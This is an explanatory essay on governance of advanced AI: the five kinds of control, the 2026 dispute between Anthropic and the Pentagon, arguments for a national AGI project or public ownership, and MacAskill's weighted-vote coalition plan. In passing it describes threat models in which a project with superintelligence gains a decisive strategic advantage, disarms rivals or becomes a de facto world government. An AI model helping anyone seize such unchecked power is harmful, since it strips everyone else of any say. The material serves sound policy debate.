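# Who should control advanced AI: one government or a constrained coalition?

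## The question and who controls advanced AI today

The debate over control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about who should decide how people build the most capable AI systems and what they may use them for. Owners, customers and regulators share control of most technologies, and this is still roughly true of AI. The question has become harder because some researchers and company heads expect AI that can do nearly all human work, including the work of soldiers and officials. Whoever directed such systems would need the cooperation of far fewer people to run an economy, an army or a state. Proposals differ over whether that power should go to one government, to a coalition of governments that limit one another, or to several companies bound by law.

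### Five kinds of control

"Control" covers at least five powers. The first is deciding what to train, including the model's size, data and skills. The second is holding the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, since anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. The third is owning the compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. The owner can rent these out or switch them off, and the model can't run without them. The fourth is writing the model spec, sometimes called a constitution, which is the set of rules for behaviour that developers train a model to follow. Whoever writes it decides whose instructions the model will carry out and which requests it will refuse. The fifth is deployment, the decision to put a model to use, whether in a public product or in secret inside a ministry or the developer's own company.

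Some writers think an AI's spec, or constitution, matters most. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, considers the first organisation to build a very capable AI. That organisation has to choose a constitution for its AI, and the obvious arrangement gives its governing board the final say on unclear passages and proposed changes. The board would then have ultimate control over how the AI behaves and over the later systems that AI helps to build. The argument assumes that training works well enough to make the model follow its constitution, and that the board keeps the weights to itself, because anyone who stole them could retrain the model to follow other rules.

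Different parties can hold these powers, as they did in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it became the first AI company to put frontier models (the most advanced ones) on classified government networks in June 2024, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The Pentagon later sought to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. After negotiations failed, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which allowed the government to keep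 its contractors from using Claude as well. In June the Department of Commerce reportedly put export controls on two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them eighteen days later.

Throughout this period, Anthropic decided what to train and wrote Claude's constitution. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google owned much of the compute, which Anthropic rented. The Pentagon decided what ran on its own systems, and for part of June the Commerce Department had a say in whether two models could go abroad. Anthropic and the Pentagon could block each other but not dictate terms. Anthropic could not make the Pentagon accept its limits, and the Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems but did not get it on the terms it wanted.

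Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In August a federal court in California ruled for the company and held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for its public statements. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery, but the Washington judges thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The law firm Steptoe reports in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude and received refusals, and that Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would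 break its terms of use. The judges accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared that a refusal in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths.

If they are right, a developer keeps some control over a model wherever the weights are, because its training continues to shape what the model does. The ruling may not last, because Anthropic has challenged it and 17 former national security officials have asked the court to reconsider.

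### How many parties, and can any of them act alone?

For each of the five powers, two further questions are how many parties share it and whether any of them can act alone. The answers vary independently, though people often treat these as one question because they assume that more parties means more restraint.

| | Someone can act alone | Nobody can act alone |
|---|---|---|
| **One state holds control** | A state that one person rules by orders | A state with a working legislature and courts |
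| **Several states hold control** | An alliance that does what its leader says | An alliance with binding votes |

In the upper row "someone" means a person or an office inside the state, and in the lower row it means a member state.

A ruler who governs by orders needs only officials, or machines, to carry out an instruction to use a model against domestic opponents. A president who faces a working legislature and courts also needs money that the legislature may withhold, and a judge may undo what he or his ministers have done, as the Californian court did with Hegseth's designation. Separation of powers divides authority in this way among bodies that can each refuse or reverse what another does. The strength of these checks varies. The judges in Washington asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and they resolved unclear points of law in the government's favour because national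 security was at issue. Separation of powers also mainly protects people inside the country. Foreigners have no seats in the legislature, and even a state with excellent courts is a single state that can act without asking anyone abroad.

An alliance may have meetings and a secretariat and still do what its leader says. The other members go along because they depend on the leader for protection or chips, or because the founding agreement gives them no right to refuse.

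Binding votes can change that, though much depends on the voting rule. Forethought suggests fixed and weighted votes for a coalition of democracies. The votes would be fixed so that no country could gain power by multiplying its population, which AI might make easy if digital citizens counted. They would be weighted because, under one country one vote, around a hundred smaller countries would each have at least a hundred times the American voting power per person. If the weights gave the largest member 52 per cent of the votes, it would decide everything under a simple majority. With the same members and a two-thirds rule, it could still block any proposal, but to pass one it would need partners with nearly another 15 per cent of the votes.

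A constrained coalition is a group of states in which no member can take specified decisions alone. Many coalitions don't meet this definition, including Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI. It began in December 2025 and had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026); the European Commission had announced its signature for the EU in June. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, among them Japan, India, Qatar and the United Kingdom, signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today reprinted in *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, called the protection of both "a shared endeavor" and resolved to set up working groups. The declaration has no voting rule and no clause that lets one signatory stop another from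 training or deploying a model. An agreement about ports, networks and chips has little need for such terms, but without them, news of a ten-state coalition on "super intelligence" doesn't show which members, if any, can block the others' decisions.

Companies are harder to place in the table. A company whose chief executive answers to nobody belongs with the state that one person rules by decree. Several competing companies under one legal system count as many parties, and each can train a model alone. Any restraint on them comes from their rivals and the law.

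### AGI, the intelligence explosion and decisive strategic advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks, more cheaply than people can. Both conditions matter, because a system that did a lawyer's work at ten times a lawyer's fee would change little, and a cheap one that failed at a fifth of the tasks in an office would still leave work for people. Some authors set a lower bar, such as the work a person can do on a computer, so two forecasts of "AGI" may concern different things. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. The Trump administration uses the phrase more loosely, so an American official who speaks of super intelligence may mean an ordinary chatbot. An executive order of 29 September 2026 tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official documents where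 they used to write "Artificial Intelligence", as STL.News reported in *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). A footnote to the San Francisco Declaration also acknowledges that for some participants the phrase just means AI.

An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so each better system would speed up work on the next. This loop might stall if there are too few chips for experiments or too few factories to make the chips, or if the easy ideas run out. Forethought's writers think an explosion is fairly likely, but they say nobody yet knows how fast it would go, how long it would last or how far it would stay inside one project. That last question matters a great deal for control, because if a project needed other firms' chips or electricity throughout, those firms could withhold them.

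A decisive strategic advantage is a lead, in technology and other means, large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Forethought's examples, which it calls speculative, include a project that raises its own army very quickly, disarms every other military power without bloodshed, or stops its rivals from ever building superintelligence. The holder might never use this ability, which makes the advantage hard to recognise from outside. Only the United States had atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, and it did not subdue the Soviet Union with them, but that alone does not show whether it was unable or unwilling to. Informed people disagree about whether a lead in AI could ever grow into such an advantage.

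### Who holds control in December 2026

Private American companies have most of the control over advanced AI today. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, decide what to train and write the specs. They mostly keep the weights of their leading models private, on machines they own or rent. Chinese companies train rival models, and several publish the weights, after which nobody can recall the copies. The US government's role is mainly to buy, permit and forbid models, as it did with Claude.

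On 4 October Trump also announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force meant to consider AI as a whole, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President Vance, Hegseth and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, are also to serve. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report is due about 1 February 2027 if the count runs from the announcement. The report is also to cover how the government handles disclosures of security breaches and recommend better responses under agencies'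 existing powers.

The force itself has none of the five kinds of control. It will not work as a research laboratory, as Financial Express noted in *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so it has no models to train or weights to guard. Its assignment is to plan and advise. Its influence will probably come through its members, who run agencies with powers over companies; Hegseth has already used his against one. Their inclinations seem fairly clear. The charter calls for plans against AI-enabled threats and, in the same sentence, for the prevention of "overregulation and regulatory capture", where capture means that regulated firms come to steer their regulator. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September. Clayton rejected it, and told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

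Two newer events don't change this picture much. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement on AI and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group, according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord and set dates for outside audits and board reviews, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

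The administration has refused outright to share control of AI with other states. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology and will not allow it (A News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He also called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management. The administration has not ruled out every understanding with a rival, since Bessent has described an unwritten one with China about human involvement in military decisions. Not everyone in Washington shares its position. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives quoted by VOA, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Other governments can still regulate what companies sell in their own markets,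 but they have no say in what an American company trains.

### The positions and where they part

Few people who defend the present arrangement expect it to survive AGI unchanged. Some people would replace it with a project run by a single government, in practice the United States, which would make the important decisions no matter which companies did the work. Others want a constrained coalition of democracies, with firms as contractors or shareholders, so that if one government turned authoritarian, its partners could refuse to cooperate. A third group would keep several companies in competition and strengthen the laws that govern them, because it distrusts any plan that puts the most capable AI in one place.

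Much of the disagreement is about facts that nobody has yet observed. The case for any central project depends on the belief that a lead in AI could become very large. If rivals will always catch up within months, there is less reason to fear whoever comes first and less to gain from being first. How risky a single-government project seems depends on whether one expects courts, legislatures and officials to hold out against a president with AGI. The case for a coalition is weaker if alliances seldom bind their strongest member, because a coalition led by the United States may then be an American project in practice. All three camps need some way to limit deployment, whether laws and overseers or technical locks that several parties hold jointly, but they disagree about which of these would work if whoever controls the AI is determined to get round them. Each camp must also account for the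 states left outside, especially China, which might accept a share of the benefits and a promise of security, or might race, steal the weights or attack.

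## The case for control by one government

Two groups want one government to control advanced AI, for different reasons. Writers on national security regard it as a weapon that the United States must build before China does and keep from spies. Supporters of public ownership, mostly on the left, object that a few rich people run the AI industry for their own benefit. Both plans are called nationalisation, but many supporters of public ownership would be appalled by the secret laboratory that security writers have in mind.

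### The security case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the security case in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his manifesto *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have an AGI project of some kind by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence". He presents this mainly as something that will happen whatever anyone wants, but he also thinks it should happen, preferably early.

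His argument begins with military power. He expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. The government would have to replace its forces within years. More urgently, it would need defences against superhuman hackers, engineered diseases and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy its nuclear weapons in a first strike. If he is right, an AGI project is a defence project even when a private company runs it. If AI changes warfare more slowly, the Pentagon could buy AI from companies as it buys aircraft, and government control would be much less urgent.

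Aschenbrenner concludes that no company should command such a weapon, because democracies put elected governments in charge of their armies and he sees no reason for an exception. A chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government without his employees' help, since AI would by then be doing most of their work. Governments can abuse power too, but he trusts courts, legislatures and officers who refuse illegal orders, because they have long experience of restraining the state. His trust in the officers is questionable, because automation could make them as dispensable as the employees. AI companies' special arrangements for governing themselves, by contrast, "collapsed the first time they were tested", he writes. He apparently means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 and soon reinstated him. The Pentagon's side used a milder version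 of Aschenbrenner's argument against Anthropic in 2026. Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* sets out this version, in which Congress, the courts and the chain of command decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and a supplier has no business deciding it through a contract.

Companies also lack protection against espionage, and Aschenbrenner thinks this alone is almost enough to justify a government project. He doubts any private company could withstand Chinese intelligence if stealing its weights became China's top priority. Keeping spies out would take strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in rooms built for classified material, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and guards for the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and describes all the leading American labs as "almost certainly" penetrated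 already. Outsiders can hardly check this claim, and even if it is true, it only shows that companies need the state's protection. Soldiers can guard a data centre without the government choosing what to train there.

Aschenbrenner wants a single chain of command because he expects a chaotic year in which the situation changes every week. He imagines people with ambiguous test results deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as a report arrives that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He argues that regulators who spend years on standards couldn't keep up, and that competing companies would respond badly because each would fear losing its place. A company one week ahead of its rival would lose the lead if it stopped for three months, while a merged project six months ahead of China could stop for that long and still be three months ahead.

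Companies could get part of this benefit without merging. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives those companies a defence against antitrust suits. LawAI's memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that developers could use such an agreement to pause or to set a common pace for larger training runs. The developers would still have to agree, and nobody could order the next step in a crisis. But Aschenbrenner himself is "not confident that a government project would be competent" in a crisis, and thinks only that startups would do worse.

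He also wants to "use every GPU we can find", meaning the chips that run most AI. Suppose three American companies each have as many chips as the largest Chinese project, and all four triple their number of chips each year. If the American companies merged, they would have as much compute as the Chinese project would have a year later. In practice they would gain less, because the companies use many of their chips to serve customers and because more compute doesn't improve models at a fixed rate. They could also make this gain only once.

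The government could control the project without the army employing the researchers. Aschenbrenner expects something more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, perhaps a joint venture between AI labs, cloud companies and the government that the labs join "more-or-less 'voluntarily'". He wants Congress to fund the project and act as a check on it, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm its key officials. By contrast, Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

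### What has happened since 2024

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on trade and security, took up the same idea. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with a role for the Pentagon. According to MeriTalk, the Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition sets a high standard for mental work but doesn't cover manual work or cost.

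Two years later the leading American companies are still separate, and the Super Intelligence Force has no laboratory. The Commission's report of November 2026 again focuses on AI, along with chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). *America's Superintelligence Project*, which supports a central project and draws on a year's work on the subject, concedes that setting up and securing one "wouldn't be easy". Altman said in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but he didn't think this was very likely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

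Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, since he gave the merger until 2028. So far, though, the government has gained influence by giving companies orders and buying shares in their suppliers, and the labs are still competing.

### The case for public ownership

In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalisation from the left in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026). He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, and takes much of his evidence from the companies and their staff. Anthropic has drafted a bill under which, as he reads it, regulators would block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. One of the company's senior researchers puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Ackerman complains that the public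 can't see into the labs, and so can't tell whether such people mean what they say or are talking up their companies before a public share sale.

After readers took his column as a plea to rescue the companies, Ackerman followed it in November with *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*. He calls ownership of AI a "sovereignty question" that the people must win, and thinks the owners should get nothing. He also objects that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, which is what Aschenbrenner wants. Moving the researchers to a secret government site would meet Ackerman's objection to private owners, but the public would see even less of their work.

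Senator Bernie Sanders argues that the public has a claim on AI because it learned from public information that companies took "without acknowledgment, without compensation" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock*, 2026). According to Wu's *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (2026), his bill would claim half of every "systemically important" company, from AI developers to chipmakers, and pay every American an annual sum. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), Wilkins and Tucker care less about such payments than about whether the public will get any meaningful say in how a handful of companies change work and public debate. They support public stakes but criticise the Trump administration for buying them with little or no public discussion.

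Some advocates would rather have the government own the resources AI companies depend on. Their model is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal body that produces electricity. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to buy government factories on the Tennessee River and lease the dam that powered them, but Congress turned him down. The TVA later extended public control over the region's power, and Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, credits public power and restrained prices with creating the conditions for growth. A similar authority for AI would help manage compute, electricity and data, as well as models for nuclear fusion, codebreaking and defence. Companies could still design most models, but a public authority that owned the data centres would strongly influence who could train them and how big they could be.

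### From buying AI to owning the company

Governments rarely start by seizing a company. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation begins with contracts, subsidies, export controls and small ownership stakes, and that in this sense it has already begun. These forms of control differ considerably in what they let the state decide.

Procurement, or buying AI, is the weakest form of government control. It lets the state decide which models run on its own systems and bargain over their terms of use. A company that depends on defence orders may have to accept whatever the Pentagon asks. But Anthropic sells mainly to software developers, as Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) points out, so it could refuse the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of Claude and survive the loss of that customer.

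The Defense Production Act goes further by letting the president compel companies as well as buy from them. He can make companies fill government orders before private ones, and the act's text also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Officials could use these powers to buy chips or rent data centres ahead of private customers. In theory they could also reserve scarce chips for developers who meet licensing conditions, though LawAI calls this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely, and no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. The act also lets the government offer subsidies, loans and purchase commitments, and demand information. The Biden administration apparently relied on that last power when it required developers to report on their training runs, the protection of their weights and their safety tests.

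The act therefore applies fairly easily to compute, but it is doubtful that it applies to the model spec. The government has to pay for what it orders, and the law does not typically let it seize a company or dictate every detail of a product, as Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* explains. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic 72 hours and threatened to use the act to make it change Claude's safeguards, then resorted to the supply-chain designation instead. Mondaq notes that developers train such safeguards into the model, so an order to remove them amounts to an order for a different model. Ackerman hopes to use the same act for confiscation, which would require a much broader reading of it.

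Security requirements can give officials influence over a laboratory's internal decisions without the government buying any shares. American export rules treat showing controlled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, LawAI explains, so a rule on model weights could let officials decide which foreign researchers may work with them. Such a rule would have little effect on models whose weights are already public. Officials can also influence when a model is released. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may submit their most powerful models for government review 30 days before release. That review is voluntary, but the administration has also controlled deployment at Anthropic and OpenAI without owning a stake in either company. It imposed controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, and it got OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to partners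 whom officials had approved, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

How much control a government gains from owning shares depends largely on their voting rights. Altman has reportedly suggested giving the government 5 per cent of OpenAI, provided that Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI do the same. A non-voting stake of this kind would bring in money but give the government no say in the company's decisions. The administration already has stakes in 40 companies, which *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) calls "bids for control". In August 2025 it became the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel by buying 9.9 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion, much of it from grants that Intel had already been promised.

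A golden share can matter more than any of these because it can carry a veto even if it is worth almost nothing. The administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. In an AI company, such a veto could cover the release of a model or the sale of its weights, but it would not let officials tell engineers what to train. Even the half share in Sanders's bill might not give officials that power, because founders often hold stock with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta but has 61 per cent of the votes.

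Full ownership would give the state the weights, the spec and the right to decide what to train and deploy. Porcaro (2026) explains how a seizure might work in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* The US Constitution lets the government take private property if it pays "just compensation", which rules out Ackerman's confiscation without payment. If a company has 100 million shares at $2 each, buying them all would cost $200 million, and buying 51 per cent, enough to choose the directors, would cost $102 million. The shareholders might reply that a president needs the approval of Congress, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 when it stopped Harry Truman from taking over steel mills.

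Anthropic might be cheaper to take over, relative to its value. Under the plan for its stock-market listing, a trust will have a share that lets it appoint most of the directors, and a company for the founders will have another with 50.1 per cent of the votes. Neither share has any claim on Anthropic's economic value. Porcaro suggests that the government could seize only these two shares and pay far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic hoped for. He admits that the approach is novel and that a court might be sceptical. The engineers could also leave, and Anthropic would still be renting much of its compute.

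### Bureaucracy and lost innovation

The usual objection is that officials would run AI badly. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* argues that officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and that bureaucracies are better at preserving procedures than at finding new ideas. Several of today's leading AI firms were unknown a few years ago. If Washington had merged the leading labs in 2020, it would have left out Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded a year later. Officials may also grow protective of the firms they depend on. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to lead the board that regulated airline routes and fares, found it so protective of the existing airlines that he helped abolish it.

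Aschenbrenner concedes much of this. He says he would "almost never advocate for heavy government involvement" in an industry. In his account of the atomic bomb, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant, and in 1941 an American committee ignored for months a British report that a bomb was inevitable. Even so, the Manhattan Project succeeded once it began in earnest. He would leave the work to contractors and the civilian market to private companies, much as Boeing built bombers for the military and then used the technology in its 707 airliner. He leaves open how to make the project competent, and complains that hardly anyone has thought about it.

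His answer is more convincing if reaching superintelligence from here mainly requires chips, money and guards. If it requires new ideas, the harm from merging the rival labs could outweigh the benefit of the extra compute. The Manhattan Project doesn't help much to decide which is true, because its scientists were working towards one fairly well-defined product.

Supporters of public ownership don't think political interference is always bad. R Street treats the Illinois steel plant as a warning about what politicians do with a veto, and Hindustan Times' *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman* adds that a government might keep a failing AI company alive to protect its stake. Wilkins and Tucker, however, see it as an advantage that public stakes in European firms such as Renault limit the movement of jobs abroad. For them, keeping a plant open may be the purpose of public ownership, so evidence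 about efficiency alone won't resolve the disagreement.

The companies' own motives are another reason for caution. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, claims that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to talk about government intervention because they want to shift their legal liabilities and shore up their finances, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026). Karp works in the same industry and offers no proof, but weak state control could well suit a company that needs rescuing.

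### One government, or only some government?

Few of these arguments show that only one government should have power over advanced AI, though most show that some government should. Sanders's argument about data also applies outside the United States, because people in many countries wrote the text from which models learned. If this gives Americans a claim to the proceeds, it gives foreigners one too. Il Foglio reports that Italy's Five Star Movement wants "state-run" AI to free public institutions from Big Tech's influence. If other countries did the same, there would be many public projects and no single government in charge.

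The security case doesn't clearly favour one government either. Its argument from compute is a reason to bring in allies, as Aschenbrenner says. He would include Britain for the AI lab DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for the chip supply chain, and NATO members for their industry, and he expects the alliance to provide "helpful checks and balances". He compares it to the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use them against others without mutual consent. He would offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. *Against Aschenbrenner* still argues that he is too pessimistic about international collaboration and doesn't properly consider a pause. But his plan for an American-led alliance is much more open to partners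 than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests.

Secrecy and speed are the better reasons to keep a project under one government. Each partner adds people who know the secrets and another government that must agree on how to respond to an emergency, such as the theft of the model's weights. Allies could reduce the delay by letting one commander run the project from day to day and keeping only a few decisions, such as military use, for a joint vote. A single government would then have the advantage only if those decisions could not wait for an ally's answer, or if the allies could not be trusted with the secrets.

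## The case for a coalition of democracies with built-in limits

Some supporters of a coalition would let the United States run an AGI project from day to day and give its allies a say in only a few decisions. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, describes a detailed plan of this kind in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces the plan and its companion notes, limiting the allies' influence in this way makes the project more feasible and less likely to be overwhelmed by bureaucracy, while keeping most of the benefits of sharing control. MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong and offers them for criticism.

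### Intelsat for AGI

Under MacAskill's plan, nine countries would found the project. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share secret intelligence as the Five Eyes. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips, which gives them bargaining power. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, because its presence as a founder might keep China away. Taiwan could buy in later as "Chinese Taipei", and China and the European Union would also be invited to buy in. He admits that this small group is unjust to most of the world's people, but he doubts that the United States would accept less influence than the plan gives it.

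Under MacAskill's draft treaty, members would give up training frontier models on their own. They would need the project's approval to use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations to train a model, and they would have to accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. These rules are meant to give the project at least a temporary monopoly on AGI. MacAskill wants the monopoly mainly because it would give the project more time. With no close rival, the project could pause for a few months during an intelligence explosion, develop helpful abilities before dangerous ones, and ban the worst uses.

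The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop models that it would own. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to stay ahead and to make the contract attractive. MacAskill would like this to start fairly soon. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments might refuse to put that much, let alone ten times as much, into a single project. He accepts that his plan would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over when to stop and start.

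Members would pay for shares, and each country's votes would match its shares. The United States would have 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The project would reserve 10 per cent for all countries "in good standing", half of it divided equally and half according to population. It would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to later members, including companies, which would receive profits but have no votes.

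Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. The draft treaty counts these as major:

- which company gets the contract, and whether companies may take over the intellectual property
- limits on the model spec, such as a rule against loyalty to any one country or person
- when to deploy a model or release its weights
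- whom to exclude from membership, and which outsiders are in good standing
- how to enforce the agreement, and whether to amend the treaty

The allies would share power over the spec, the weights and deployment, while the United States could decide most questions about what to train and would host half the data centres. To stop the United States from taking over after AGI arrived, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to switches that could shut the data centres down.

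All this would be temporary. The members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. An expert committee could decide whether AGI had arrived. MacAskill hopes that people will design better institutions once they have had time to think and AGI to help them. But the draft has no rule for what happens if the members can't agree, and a member that did well under the interim rules could gain by delaying.

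Countries outside the project could benefit from it too. To be in good standing, a country would have to show that it had trained no model above the limit without permission, and refrain from attacking members. It would then receive part of the profits, access to some of the models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill thinks this is fairer than keeping the benefits for members, and hopes it will make outsiders less inclined to steal the weights or race.

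### Why several governments, and why democracies?

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar make the main argument for sharing control among several governments in *AGI and World Government*. They think that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, even if nobody planned it. It would then be extremely important that the project not become an autocracy. Forethought argues that if several governments have some control and one turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it.

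MacAskill gives two further reasons to expect a coalition to stay democratic. Each country will fear that the others might overpower it, so it will demand checks when the members write the rules. He also thinks that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader is safer than one chosen at random. This second reason is strongest if the leaders have roughly equal votes, because a leader with 52 per cent of the votes decides every ordinary question, whatever the median leader thinks.

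The coalition would exclude most of the world, even though it might end up governing it. MacAskill and Hadshar defend this on two grounds. First, they argue that the United States would not give up enough power for a global democracy, and that people who press for one may end up with an American project instead. Second, they think most of the gain in moral diversity comes from the first step away from autocracy. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. But the number of people is a poor measure of the variety of their views. The comparison also does little to address the objection of someone who would have no vote in the world government she lived under, even if people much like her could vote.

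Proponents of a democratic coalition argue, most controversially, that a global democracy might choose authoritarian rule. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join the coalition, only 31 per cent approved.

*Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (Pew Research Center, 2024) reports a survey that matches this description, with a median of 31 per cent across the 24 countries and a range from 8 per cent in Sweden to 85 per cent in India. The 64 per cent probably comes from weighting each country by its population, which makes India count for far more than Sweden. This weighting suits a world where every person has a vote. If every country had one vote instead, the median would be a better guide, and the contrast with the likely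 members would disappear.

People who approve of a strong leader in a survey don't necessarily want to abolish democracy. When Pew Research Center asked people what would improve democracy in their country, hardly anyone suggested replacing it. Even in Greece, Israel and Spain, where the suggestion was most common, only 1 per cent made it. But many citizens of democracies approve of a strong leader or military rule, including 38 per cent of Americans under 30 and 47 per cent of British people with below-median incomes. The survey gives some support for starting the coalition with democracies, but it doesn't show that their governments can be trusted.

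MacAskill and Hadshar want votes weighted roughly by population, with the weights then fixed, but they note that these aims will eventually conflict. If one member's population grows tenfold and another's stays the same, weights that were fair at the start will become badly disproportionate. This is another reason to make the first arrangement temporary.

### Who could outvote whom?

If all the shares carry votes, the United States can block any major decision but can't pass one alone. With all eight other founders it has 67 per cent, which is just enough. Those eight average slightly less than 2 per cent each, so if one of average size refused, the remaining founders would need votes from outside the group.

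This makes the founders look more powerful than they are. The United States could get its missing votes from later buyers and countries in good standing, which would together have up to 33 per cent. To stop it, opponents would need just over a third of all votes, or about 70 per cent of those the United States doesn't hold. So large a group could be hard to keep together, because many of the voters might depend on American protection or chips.

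Shares sold to companies weaken the allies' position because those shares carry no votes. Suppose companies buy 22 of the 23 points on sale, and major decisions require two thirds of the remaining votes. The United States then has 52 of 78 votes, which is exactly two thirds, and can pass major decisions alone.

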